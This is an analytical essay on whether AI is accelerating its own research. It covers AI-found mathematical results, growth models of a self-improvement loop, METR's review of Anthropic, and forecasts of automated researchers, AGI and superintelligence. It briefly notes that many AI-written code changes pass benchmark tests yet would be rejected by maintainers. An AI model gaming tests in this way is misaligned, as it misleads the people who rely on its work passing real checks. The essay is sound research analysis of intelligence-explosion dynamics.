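Mathematics provides better evidence that AI can be original. An open problem has no known solution to copy, and whether a proof is correct doesn't depend on who wrote it. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026), OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model that also produced its claimed proof about the Navier–Stokes equations. Many come with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. TNW's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (October 2026) reports OpenAI's warning that the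 results without such proofs could contain errors.

The number 722 counts a minor extension of a known theorem and a major discovery equally, so it is less informative than it looks. Publication counts have the same problem. Brand (2026), in *Where is the acceleration of science?*, analysed papers on the preprint site arXiv and found that although the number of papers grew, each paper doesn't seem to contain more results than before.

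Lists of problems that mathematicians drew up in advance are a better guide to importance. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), a note by Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush, counts three problems from such lists that people solved with AI in 2026. One was the Jacobian conjecture, which Stephen Smale had put on his 1998 list of problems for the next century. The conjecture is that if a function built from polynomials passes a certain test for being reversible near every point, then it is reversible as a whole. The mathematician Alpöge and Claude Fable found a counterexample in three or more dimensions. A computer can check it by multiplying out the formulas to confirm that the function passes the test, then confirming that two different inputs give the same output.

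Three solutions are weak evidence of faster progress, as METR says, because these lists are short and mathematicians solve few of the problems in any year. But a single important result may be enough to show that AI can contribute something original. It is still unclear how much of the originality came from people. METR warns that simple prompts can hide human expertise in choosing the problem, training the model and checking the answer. In Anthropic's work on the Riemann hypothesis, an employee who was not a mathematician asked Claude to attempt the problem and let it make the mathematical choices. Even then, mathematicians had posed the question and developed the concepts Claude used.

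These results count against the view that AI can only repeat what it has read. They are weaker evidence against the abstraction barrier, the claim that AI can't form basic new concepts, because a system can solve a very hard problem using existing concepts. Most useful inventions in machine learning, including reasoning models, have needed only existing concepts.

### From proofs to learning systems

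Someone who finds a better learning method can demonstrate it without explaining where the idea came from, as they could with a counterexample, but the demonstration takes far more work. A proof needs no further testing once it passes the checker, while a training method that does better in a small test must still be tested in a large model. Automatic tests are imperfect even in programming. According to a March 2026 entry in METR's *Notes*, project maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified, a screened version of SWE-bench.

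The time each test takes also limits the search. Five agents that each run half-hour trials for 48 hours can complete at most 480 trials. If a trial takes a month and occupies a whole computing cluster, a laboratory can run twelve a year. Chen and colleagues expect this problem in their own field, where some failures may appear only after a model has worked for days. An AI that learned to predict the outcome of an experiment would need fewer trials, but predicting outcomes well is a large part of research judgement.

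If easy checking were all that mattered, AI should have sped up the tuning of small training programs as much as anything. The public record doesn't show this. METR's note looks for recent changes in the rate of discovery in several fields:

| Field | Change in 2026 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Software vulnerabilities | Sharp acceleration | OpenSSL, a security library, disclosed 39 by early August, compared with 6 in all of 2025 |
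| Mathematics | Some acceleration, hard to measure | Three problems from established lists solved with AI |
| Algorithmic efficiency | No clear acceleration | Five AI contributions to the nanoGPT competition, a small share of its total progress |

In the nanoGPT competition, people try to train a small language model to a fixed loss in the shortest time on fixed hardware. This is a small version of the work a self-improving AI would do, and it rewards both faster code and better learning methods. Training time fell about 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, mostly through human work. In a similar contest for image classifiers, an AI system cut the record time by about 23 percent, which is not unusually large for that contest. Kirgis and colleagues list a report from the company Prime Intellect that its agents beat a human baseline on nanoGPT, so the agents can clearly compete, but they had not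 changed the overall pace by August.

METR calls this a puzzle and suggests several explanations. People may have spent much more on AI searches for vulnerabilities than on searches for efficient algorithms. AI may find some kinds of problem harder than others. Laboratories may also keep their best methods secret, which would hide the discoveries that matter most here. Unlike mathematicians, who gain by publishing proofs, companies that find better ways to train models have good reason to keep them secret.

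None of the efficiency gains that METR attributes to AI resembles the move from LSTMs to transformers. But people rarely make changes of that size either, so a year or so of serious research by AI systems without one is very weak evidence that they couldn't make the next.

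## Can a self-improvement loop sustain itself?

An AI that contributes useful ideas to AI research speeds the research up, but the speed-up may not last. Each improvement makes the AI a better researcher but also uses up one of the easier discoveries, leaving harder ones for the next round. If the gain in ability outweighs the added difficulty, the loop accelerates even without growth in outside inputs such as staff or chips. The loop slows down if the added difficulty is larger, even when AI does all of the work. A small difference between the two effects can decide which happens.

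### Better researchers, harder problems

Let $A$ stand for software efficiency, so that if $A$ doubles, a developer needs half as much compute to reach the same level of performance. Let $R$ stand for research effort. In the simplest model,

$$\frac{\dot{A}}{A} = R^{\lambda}A^{-\beta}$$

The left side is the growth rate of $A$. The exponent $\lambda$ (lambda) measures how much extra research effort helps. At $\lambda = 1$, doubling the effort doubles the growth rate. The exponent is lower if researchers often duplicate each other's work. The exponent $\beta$ (beta) measures how quickly new improvements become harder to find. At $\beta = 1$, each doubling of efficiency halves the growth rate unless research effort rises.

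With a fixed number of human researchers and $\beta = 1$, each doubling takes twice as long as the last. Steady progress therefore requires more and more research. Cunningham and colleagues report that this has been the usual pattern in industries from agriculture to semiconductors.

AI could change this by supplying the research effort itself. If the researchers are programs running on a fixed stock of chips, doubling their efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many of them. Research effort then grows in step with software efficiency, so $R = A$ and

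$$\frac{\dot{A}}{A} = A^{\lambda-\beta}$$

Suppose $\beta = 1$ and the first doubling takes a year. At $\lambda = 1.2$, each doubling of $A$ raises the growth rate by a factor of $2^{0.2}$, or about 1.15, so each doubling takes about 13 percent less time than the one before. At $\lambda = 0.8$, each doubling takes about 15 percent longer than the one before.

| $\lambda$ | Time for the tenth doubling | Time for all ten doublings |
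|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 3.4 months | 5.8 years |
| 1.0 | 1 year | 10 years |
| 0.8 | 3.5 years | 20 years |

At $\lambda = 1.2$, infinitely many doublings would take only about 7.7 years. This is an intelligence explosion in the strict sense, so the model must stop being accurate before then. At $\lambda = 0.8$, progress slows down even though AI does all the research, so fully automating research is not enough to produce acceleration.

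Acceleration depends only on whether $\lambda$ is larger than $\beta$. It does not require a $\lambda$ above 1, which may seem implausible because the second thousand researchers rarely achieve more than the first thousand. With $\lambda = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.5$, each doubling would take about 7 percent less time than the one before. Better software may make each AI researcher more able as well as cheaper to run, in which case $R$ would grow faster than $A$.

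### When researchers have to wait for chips

This model leaves out experiments. A larger team of AI researchers can propose more training runs, but if the chips are already busy, most of the proposals have to wait. To include this, let $E$ be the compute available for experiments, and suppose that

$$R = \frac{1}{0.9/A + 0.1/E}$$

The weights are only illustrative. They make AI labour nine times as important as experimental compute at the start, when $A$ and $E$ both equal 1. If $E$ never grows, $R$ can't exceed 10, however many AI researchers there are. With $\lambda = 1.2$ and $\beta = 1$, the growth rates, relative to the starting rate, are:

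| Software efficiency $A$ | Labour only | With fixed compute for experiments |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.15 | 1.02 |
| 4 | 1.32 | 0.96 |
| 16 | 1.74 | 0.58 |
| 1,024 | 4.00 | 0.015 |

The loop accelerates until software is 1.8 times as efficient as at the start, and then it slows. After ten doublings of efficiency, growth is about 65 times slower than it was initially, though progress never quite stops. An observer who measured the loop early on would have seen slight acceleration and might have missed the bottleneck.

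A company could raise the limit by buying more chips, but the loop would then depend on outside investment, so it wouldn't be self-sustaining.

Better software might also remove the bottleneck by reducing the compute that each experiment needs. If every doubling of $A$ halves that compute, the same chips can run twice as many experiments, and the equation reduces to $R = A$ again. This works if small experiments are enough to find the next improvement. If researchers instead have to test ideas on models near the largest size their compute allows, they will use each gain in efficiency to train larger or better models, and the number of full-scale experiments will stay the same. The transformer gives some support to the second possibility, because its measured advantage over the older architecture grew with scale. Much of the disagreement about an intelligence explosion is about how much researchers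 can learn from small models.

Inputs other than experimental compute could also limit the loop. Cunningham and colleagues list human judgement, high-quality data, the compute for training new models, and the compute for running the AI researchers. A shortage of any of them matters only if AI can't make up for it with more of something else.

### How strong the feedback is now

The general condition for self-sustaining acceleration in Cunningham and colleagues' model is

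$$\varepsilon_{\dot{A},A} + \varepsilon_{\dot{A},C}\,\varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

Each $\varepsilon$ (epsilon) is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by one percent. $C$ is the capability of AI models. The term on the left measures how existing software affects the discovery of more, with AI's help held constant. In the simple model above, it equals $1-\beta$. The product measures the feedback through AI, in which more efficient software makes models more capable and more capable models find further improvements. In the simple model, it equals $\lambda$, so the condition again becomes $\lambda > \beta$.

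Tom Davidson, Daniel Eth and their colleagues argue that this second loop could cause an explosion. Past data, including Eth and Davidson's own estimates, suggest that $\varepsilon_{\dot{A},A}$ is below 1, so software progress could not have sustained itself while people did the research. AI systems doing the research would add a loop that barely existed when those data were collected. Loops that are each too weak to accelerate progress can also do so together. If $\beta = 1$ and the AI loop contributes 0.8, progress slows, but if revenue from better AI pays for more chips and adds another 0.3, the total is 1.1 and progress accelerates. This revenue loop would work more slowly than the software loop because it requires building factories and power plants.

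Cunningham and colleagues tested whether this condition holds today using the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. They calculate that each one-point rise must make AI research at least 15 percent more productive for the loop to sustain itself. Using reports of how much AI helps engineers, they estimate that the actual gain has been about 9 percent per point since coding agents came out. If these gains compound, a ten-point rise makes research about 2.4 times as productive, but research would need to become 4 times as productive to keep up with the growing difficulty. They conclude that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough".

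They call this a rough calculation, and the 9 percent could be too high or too low. Engineers may exaggerate how much AI helps them, and engineering is only part of research. But the return has been rising, so an average since the launch of coding agents may understate its current value. On these figures, the return would have to rise by about two thirds to reach the threshold. The technology writer Ramez Naam thinks the feedback is much further away and would have to become 5 to 10 times stronger. The data are too limited to rule out either a loop that is nearly self-sustaining or one that is far from it.

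Other evidence suggests that AI is already a large help. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. METR researcher Thomas Kwa (2026) infers that coding agents alone have more than doubled the effective output of an Anthropic researcher. He assumes that code is as good and as concise as it was before 2025. If AI writes twice as many lines to do the same job, the eightfold rise in code is only a fourfold rise in work done. Kwa also warns that others at METR disagree with his conclusion.

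Testing the condition requires a reliable estimate of researchers' output and a measure of how much more capable the models had to become to raise it. Productivity doubles in about five ECI points if it grows at the required 15 percent per point, and in about eight if it grows at 9 percent. A doubling alone therefore doesn't show whether the loop meets the threshold.

### Fast progress without self-amplification

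Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reaches a closely related threshold by asking whether a small improvement grows or shrinks as it passes from one generation of AI to the next. Epidemiologists use a similar number for infections, the average number of people whom each patient infects. Burtsev's version is

$$\mathcal{R}_{\mathrm{AI}} = \frac{\chi a}{\sigma}$$

Here $a$ is how much a gain in AI capability could raise the productivity of later research, $\chi$ (chi) is the fraction of that benefit that survives review, testing and integration into the next system, and $\sigma$ (sigma) is how quickly further progress gets harder. Improvements grow from one cycle to the next if $\mathcal{R}_{\mathrm{AI}}$ is above 1 and shrink if it is below 1. In the simple model, $\mathcal{R}_{\mathrm{AI}}$ equals $\lambda/\beta$, which is 1.2 and 0.8 in the two cases above.

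A laboratory can raise $\chi$ without removing people. If its staff check and adopt AI-generated ideas efficiently, the laboratory keeps most of their benefit. Even a fully autonomous system would have a low $\chi$ if most of its ideas failed evaluation.

The formula does not include the pace of research. If a company doubles its staff and computers, progress speeds up, but each improvement's effect on later research and the rate at which problems get harder can both stay the same, leaving $\mathcal{R}_{\mathrm{AI}}$ unchanged. A rich company can therefore make very fast progress with a loop that would fade if its investment stopped growing. Conversely, a loop just above the threshold would at first look like ordinary progress.

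The time needed to build and release a successor also limits how fast a loop can amplify improvements. In Burtsev's model, the rate of amplification cannot exceed $\ln \mathcal{R}_{\mathrm{AI}}/\tau$, where $\tau$ is the length of a full cycle. If $\mathcal{R}_{\mathrm{AI}}$ is 1.5 and a cycle takes six months, an initial advantage takes at least ten months to double, however much research the company does within each cycle.

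A loop that crosses the threshold may not stay above it. In one example, Burtsev sets today's capability at 0 and the limit of the current research paradigm at 1, and assumes that problems get harder as capability approaches the limit, with $\sigma = 2/(1-x)$ at capability $x$. For illustration, he puts AGI at 0.5 and superintelligence at 0.8. If the realised gain, $\chi a$, stays at 5, $\mathcal{R}_{\mathrm{AI}}$ falls from 2.5 today to 1.25 at AGI, 1 at a capability of 0.6, and 0.5 at superintelligence. The loop would therefore help AI reach human level but drop below the threshold before AI went far beyond it. If AGI were at 0.7 instead, the loop would drop below the threshold before AI reached human level, and the mathematics doesn't determine where AGI belongs on the scale. A new paradigm could also push the limit further away.

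Several companies can form a self-amplifying loop even if none of them has one alone. Suppose each improvement at one of two companies leads to another 0.7 times as large at the same company in the next cycle. It also leads to one 0.4 times as large at the other company, through published papers, shared software or staff who change jobs. Each company alone is below the threshold of 1, but together their improvements grow by a factor of 1.1 each cycle. Someone who measures only one company could therefore miss a loop that runs through the whole industry.

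### METR inside Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic is the most detailed attempt to measure acceleration inside an AI company. Anthropic invited METR to review its data. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published their findings on 5 November. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* notes that METR accepts no payment for its work, though AI companies give it access to their models.

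METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, how much of any acceleration came from AI, and what might stop it. It saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of algorithmic efficiency and training compute, staff numbers, and internal surveys, and held about 15 interviews. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's account of this access, in which METR also reports that Anthropic withheld a small amount of relevant information as too sensitive.

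The main measure was Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR judged more broadly that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

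METR expected less. According to the summary of its findings, reprinted in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a marked acceleration would be surprising because returns diminish and progress depends on growing compute. Some other input would probably have to grow a great deal to compensate. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

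METR's best guess is that AI assistance accounts for about 80 percent of the acceleration, though Infobae reports that METR considers this very uncertain. If the guess is right, AI supplied roughly 0.7 of the 0.9 increase over Anthropic's old pace, and without it the company would have moved at about 1.2 times that pace. METR also thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

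METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the change. Anthropic's training compute could still have been growing and contributing to progress, as long as its growth didn't speed up. Other inputs, such as more staff or more computation for running AI agents, could explain the change. The finding therefore removes the most obvious alternative explanation but doesn't prove that AI was responsible.

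Anthropic's employees reported far larger effects. In informal polls on the company's Slack, users of its most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. METR gives these answers very little weight, because respondents put little effort into them and a company doesn't necessarily speed up as much as its individual employees do. But the two figures need not conflict. If AI made staff 12 times as fast at half of their work and no faster at the rest, they would be about 1.8 times as fast overall.

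METR found no evidence of a major bottleneck in algorithms, data, training compute or experimental compute that would stop progress within the next 12 months. It is not confident in this finding, because its understanding changed several times as Anthropic supplied more details. The finding is also weaker evidence than it seems that a loop can sustain itself, because a company that keeps buying chips may never run into the limit that fixed experimental compute would impose.

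A doubled pace also does not show that the loop can sustain itself. In the simple model with $\lambda$ and $\beta$ both equal to 1, if AI doubles research effort once and then stops increasing it, software efficiency immediately grows twice as fast. But growth returns to its old rate by the time efficiency has doubled, because further progress has become harder. METR has measured a large speed-up, but telling whether it will last would require measuring how much each new generation of models adds to research and how much harder the remaining problems have become.

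### Evidence that outsiders can't check

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it, so another expert might have read it differently.

Even the published estimate depends on models that the public can't use. Three of them, which METR calls Models 2, 3 and 4, finished training between July and October 2026. The internal models make it much harder to argue that Anthropic made a single jump with Claude Mythos and otherwise kept to its earlier pace, an explanation that thezvi notes would be arguable from the released models alone. They also raise the estimate above the one in the Claude Haiku 5.5 system card, which did not include all of them.

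| Document | Reported speed-up |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's public risk report, August 2026 | Less than 2× |
| Private version of the same report | Slightly below 2×, possibly above |
| Claude Opus 5.5 system card, September 2026 | At least 1.5× |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 system card | 1.7× |
| METR, November 2026 | 1.9× |

The table does not show steady acceleration. The August figures describe how much AI speeds up research, while the 1.7 and 1.9 describe how fast benchmark scores rise, and they draw on different sets of models. September's "at least 1.5" is also compatible with November's 1.9.

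METR's sharper criticism is that Anthropic's public August report, as a whole, understated how much AI was speeding up research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public report with the private version. The public version stated that AI was speeding up research "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and thought "roughly two" would have told readers more.

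The difference between 1.9 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either number, but it matters for Anthropic's safety policy, which includes thresholds for acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that its models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further after reading the November assessment and wrote that Anthropic appeared to have passed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

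Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on the day METR published. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement, in which he agrees with many of METR's conclusions, including that AI is speeding up research, but says it is hard to tell by how much. He accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check but defends them, saying the details are commercially sensitive and would help other developers go faster, which would increase the risks METR is worried about. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks.

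That defence is reasonable for information about training methods. It's less convincing for summary measures, such as the share of spending that goes to each input or the share of technical advances that AI produced. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies for these numbers and think it would be feasible to publish them. Without them, outsiders can't estimate the strength of the feedback well enough to tell whether it is near the threshold.

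### Well-specified tasks and ordinary work

Anthropic's index relies on tasks that a program or another model can mark. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, by Chan and Huamani, reports METR's warning that the acceleration may not extend beyond such tasks to "messy" work, where success is harder to define. METR also suspects that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look better by comparison.

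The estimate may also be too low. METR saw signs that some growth rates had risen again recently, and the index has at times risen more slowly than the models' effects outside the laboratory. Further automation of research could also increase the speed-up.

Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the bias towards tidy tasks is large. He uses data on how people at OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. Their tasks are messier than benchmark tasks, and the models can handle only much shorter ones. From June to October 2026, the length of real tasks that OpenAI's systems could complete 80 percent of the time grew far more slowly than METR's benchmark trend implied. Naam's analysis uses little or no data from Anthropic, so it can't show that METR's estimate is wrong, but it does give a good reason not to assume that twice the progress on benchmarks means twice the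 progress at ordinary work.

The distinction matters even more for AGI, which would have to do the messy work too. Neither growth models nor indexes of this kind measure how far current systems are from AGI. Suppose AGI were 40 points above current systems on an index that had been rising by 10 points a year. Doubling the pace would cut the wait from four years to two. But if AGI also required an ability that the index didn't measure, such as learning from months of experience in a job, the index couldn't be used to estimate when AGI would arrive.

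Software efficiency is an even weaker guide because, as Cunningham and colleagues note, it could keep rising after models hit a hard ceiling on capability. Suppose capability equals $100 - 50/A$, where $A$ is software efficiency and starts at 1. The first doubling of efficiency raises capability from 50 to 75, but after ten doublings it is still just below 100. If human level were 120 on the same scale, models would not reach it even with an intelligence explosion in software efficiency.

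Faster progress on well-specified tasks could still bring AGI closer. Models better at coding and running experiments give researchers more chances to find what is missing. A missing ability can also become a well-specified task once someone finds a good way to test it. ARC Prize created such a test using unfamiliar games, and scores rose sharply within months.

It is harder to do the same for research judgement or learning on the job, because a fair test may take months and people may disagree about the result. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up their work mainly by assisting them and that its fully autonomous contributions are still less important, though METR saw signs that this would soon change. If AI systems began to make progress on abilities that take months to test, without more staff or chips, that would be much stronger evidence about AGI than another rise in the index.

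## When do forecasters expect each threshold?

METR's report on Anthropic appeared on 5 November 2026 and changed some of the field's best-known forecasts within a week. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) belong to the AI Futures Project, the group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they wrote that AI will probably be able to take over all AI research in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They are less sure about other work, and put the chance that AI could do all white-collar jobs before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent. People have called both events AGI, so a forecast for AGI needs to specify the event it refers to.

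### From automated coder to superintelligence

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) simulates AI development through five milestones:

- An automated coder can replace a company's entire coding staff.
- A superhuman AI researcher also matches the best human researcher's "research taste", meaning skill at choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from them. It makes human AI researchers obsolete.
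- A superintelligent AI researcher beats the company's top researcher by twice the margin between that person and the median researcher.
- A top-expert-dominating AI is at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.
- A superintelligence beats the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks by twice the margin between them and the median professional.

If the median professional scored 100 on a task and the best person scored 130, a superintelligence would need to score 190. That is well above any individual, but the system would not have to outperform a whole research field, which Genewein and colleagues do require.

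The group's members use "AGI" to mean the top-expert-dominating AI. This demanding definition is partly why AGI comes after automated research in their sequence. A system that did most office work about as well as a median adult could arrive earlier, but it would not appear on their list.

The model calculates the gaps between milestones rather than assuming them. The time from automated coder to superhuman researcher depends on how much faster coding speeds up research, how good the AI's research taste already is, and how quickly that taste improves. Once AI does all the research, further acceleration depends on whether its taste improves faster than new ideas get harder to find. Superintelligence follows within months in some simulations, but in others the acceleration fades and superintelligence doesn't arrive until more compute is available.

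In December 2025, Eli Lifland gave a 30 percent chance that superintelligence would follow an automated coder within a year, and 60 percent within three years. The AI Futures Project warns that its conversion from research ability to general ability is very rough, and its estimate of the gap between automated research and AGI depends on that conversion.

### How the dates moved during 2026

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. Lifland's moved by a similar amount, to mid-2030. The update describes the milestone as the point at which a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The engineers could still be doing useful work at that point, as long as the AI's contribution was worth more.

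At first the group dated this milestone by extrapolating METR's time horizons, but nobody knows what length of task corresponds to replacing a coding team. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) preferred to extrapolate "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2 in August, that the excess over 1 was doubling every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. On those estimates, the excess grows from 1 to 19 in about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028. If the excess doubled every three and a half months, the date would be November 2027.

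Lifland and colleagues read METR's findings as a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. Even Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the most aggressive, had given less than a 4 percent chance of that by November. He had previously put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 at 50 percent. Lifland's median date for the same milestone moved from about 2030 to 2027. Since a superhuman researcher can also do all the coding, these forecasts replace the April dates for an automated coder.

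The group tried several methods, which put the arrival of the superhuman researcher between February 2027 and mid-2028. The earliest date came from keeping only the existing model's simulations that matched METR's estimate. Fewer than 4% of Kokotajlo's simulations had reached that pace, so this date depends on unusual runs of a model that had just made a bad prediction. The group looked for why the prediction was wrong but reached no firm conclusion. The agreement among the simpler methods is also weaker evidence than it looks, because several of them use data from Anthropic, including its employees' estimates of their own productivity.

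In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of the revision but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent. He thinks forecasters should have revised their estimates months earlier, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already described their internal pace.

### Forecasts for different events

Other forecasters use similar but not identical milestones. Jack Clark of Anthropic has given odds on an AI that builds its successor with no human involvement. OpenAI has a target date for an automated AI researcher, which The Indian Express still reported in November, though a target date is not a probability estimate. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses eight parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Project's model.

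Inc. Russia reports that Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, raised his AGI estimate in late November after several AI-assisted results in mathematics and physics, some of which have not yet been independently checked. Metaculus, a public forecasting site, has separate questions on "weakly general" and general AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* surveyed AI experts and superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. It defines AGI as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

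| Event | Forecaster and date | Forecast | Condition or status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated coder | Kokotajlo, April 2026 | Median mid-2028 | Superseded in November |
| Automated coder | Lifland, April 2026 | Median mid-2030 | Superseded in November |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Likely in 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Successor built without people | Clark, May 2026 | About 30% by 2027, 60% by end of 2028 | None given |
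| Automated AI researcher | OpenAI, cited November 2026 | March 2028 | Company target |
| 99% of AI research and development automated | METR, February 2026 | About 2032 | Output of a simple model |
| Weakly general AI | Metaculus, July 2026 | August 2028 | None given |
| First general AI system | Metaculus, July 2026 | October 2032 | None given |
| AGI | Legg, November 2026 | 65% by 2028, up from 50% | None given |
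| Top-expert-dominating AI | Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | 35–65% before 2028 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| AGI, in the survey's sense | Experts, spring 2026 | Median 2050 | AGI arrives before 2100 |
| AGI, in the survey's sense | Superforecasters, spring 2026 | Median 2047 | AGI arrives before 2100 |
| Superintelligence | Lifland, December 2025 | 60% within three years | Counted from an automated coder |

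The condition on the survey's medians is easy to overlook. The experts gave AGI an 80 percent chance of arriving before 2100, and if it does, a 50 percent chance by 2050 and 75 percent by 2065. An unconditional chance of 50 percent requires a conditional chance of 62.5 percent, which falls at around 2057. (This is approximate, because medians from different answers don't combine exactly.)

### How much of the spread comes from definitions?

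The cleanest comparison comes from Metaculus, where two similar-sized groups of forecasters, at the same time, put general AI about four years after weakly general AI. Changing the definition can move the forecast much further. The AI Futures Project cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median date for AGI was 2047 under one definition and 2116 under another. The answers also changed a great deal depending on whether the survey asked for the probability by a given year or the year for a given probability, so some of the gap may reflect hurried guesses.

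The widest gap in the table is between Lifland and colleagues, who give top-expert-dominating AI a 35 to 65 percent chance before 2028, and the Forecasting Research Institute's experts, who gave AGI only a 25 percent chance by 2039, even assuming that it arrives this century. Definitions can't explain this gap, because the standards are at least comparable. Top-expert-dominating AI has to match the best experts, while the institute's AGI only has to beat the 90th percentile, but in every occupation. The institute surveyed its experts in spring, before METR's report, and some may have changed their minds since. But the AI Futures Project already expected much faster progress in April.

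The experts also don't expect AI to stall soon. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* found the two groups' forecasts of data-centre capacity statistically indistinguishable, at 92 and 86 gigawatts by the end of 2030. The experts forecast that by 2030 a model will succeed 80 percent of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours, while the superforecasters said 2028. The median expert therefore expects about twenty years between that milestone and AGI. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect a much shorter interval because they think AI will do the remaining research.

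### Disagreement about the loop

METR (2025) tested this kind of disagreement directly in a pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute. Eight experts and ten superforecasters estimated the chance that AI progress would become three times as fast, meaning that effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. For example, if it had grown tenfold a year, or a millionfold in six years, it would have to grow a thousandfold a year to match that in two.

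The experts' median forecast was 20 percent and the superforecasters' was 8 percent. Both groups then forecast again, assuming that AI would outperform people at open-ended research projects lasting a month. The experts' median barely changed, to 20.5 percent, while the superforecasters' rose to 18 percent. METR concludes that seeing whether AI can do such projects would resolve most of the disagreement about acceleration. High scores on day-long research tasks would resolve little of it, because many participants already expected them by 2027.

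Even assuming that AI could do month-long research, both the experts and the superforecasters thought a threefold acceleration unlikely. This may reflect doubts about the strength of the self-improvement loop, but the deadline also matters. A two-year period that ends before 2029 must begin by the start of 2027, which leaves little time for new research ability to have an effect. When both groups instead assumed that an expert panel agreed AI could replace human researchers, the experts thought the acceleration more likely than not, but some superforecasters remained much more doubtful.

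The groups also disagreed about what would follow. The experts' median probability was above 18 percent for each of four extreme events, such as global energy use doubling or halving within a year. The superforecasters' median was below 0.5 percent for each, and the gap remained even assuming a threefold or tenfold acceleration. In their written explanations, the experts generally took threefold acceleration to imply AGI, while the superforecasters were split on this. The medians are only suggestive because there were so few participants and some answers differed by orders of magnitude.

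Models are just as sensitive to assumptions about acceleration. METR found that changing one parameter in the original AI Futures Model, with the data and every other parameter held fixed, could move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. That parameter sets whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last.

### Disagreement about missing ideas

Some forecasters expect later dates because they think AI still lacks an essential ability. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued that AI companies would not pay to train models on individual programs such as Excel if those models were about to learn on the job as people do. He also found it implausible that automated researchers could discover human-like learning while lacking the basic learning abilities of a child.

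The first argument is good evidence about what the companies expected at the time. The second is weaker, since engineers can design an aircraft without being able to fly. But a researcher who can't learn from months of failed experiments is at a real disadvantage. Patel has since changed his forecast. Salvaggio reports that by November 2026, Patel expected AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030 or earlier.

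Kokotajlo is skeptical of most claims about the limits of current methods because he has repeatedly seen supposed limits overcome, but he named continual learning and data efficiency as two that seemed plausible. He therefore agreed fairly closely with Patel's December 2025 view of what might be missing, but they disagreed about whether it would hold AI back for long.

### Recent track records

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most, and AI experts had underestimated it by less. Company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that what they promised within six months tended to take six to 18 months. If the same ratio held over longer periods, which nobody has tested, OpenAI's automated researcher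 would arrive between March 2028 and late 2030.

This record is a reason to give the survey's late dates less weight. But it covers short-term progress, and forecasters who predict the next benchmark well can still misjudge how far off AGI is. Naam also applies his objection about tidy and messy tasks to the AI Futures Project's forecasts.

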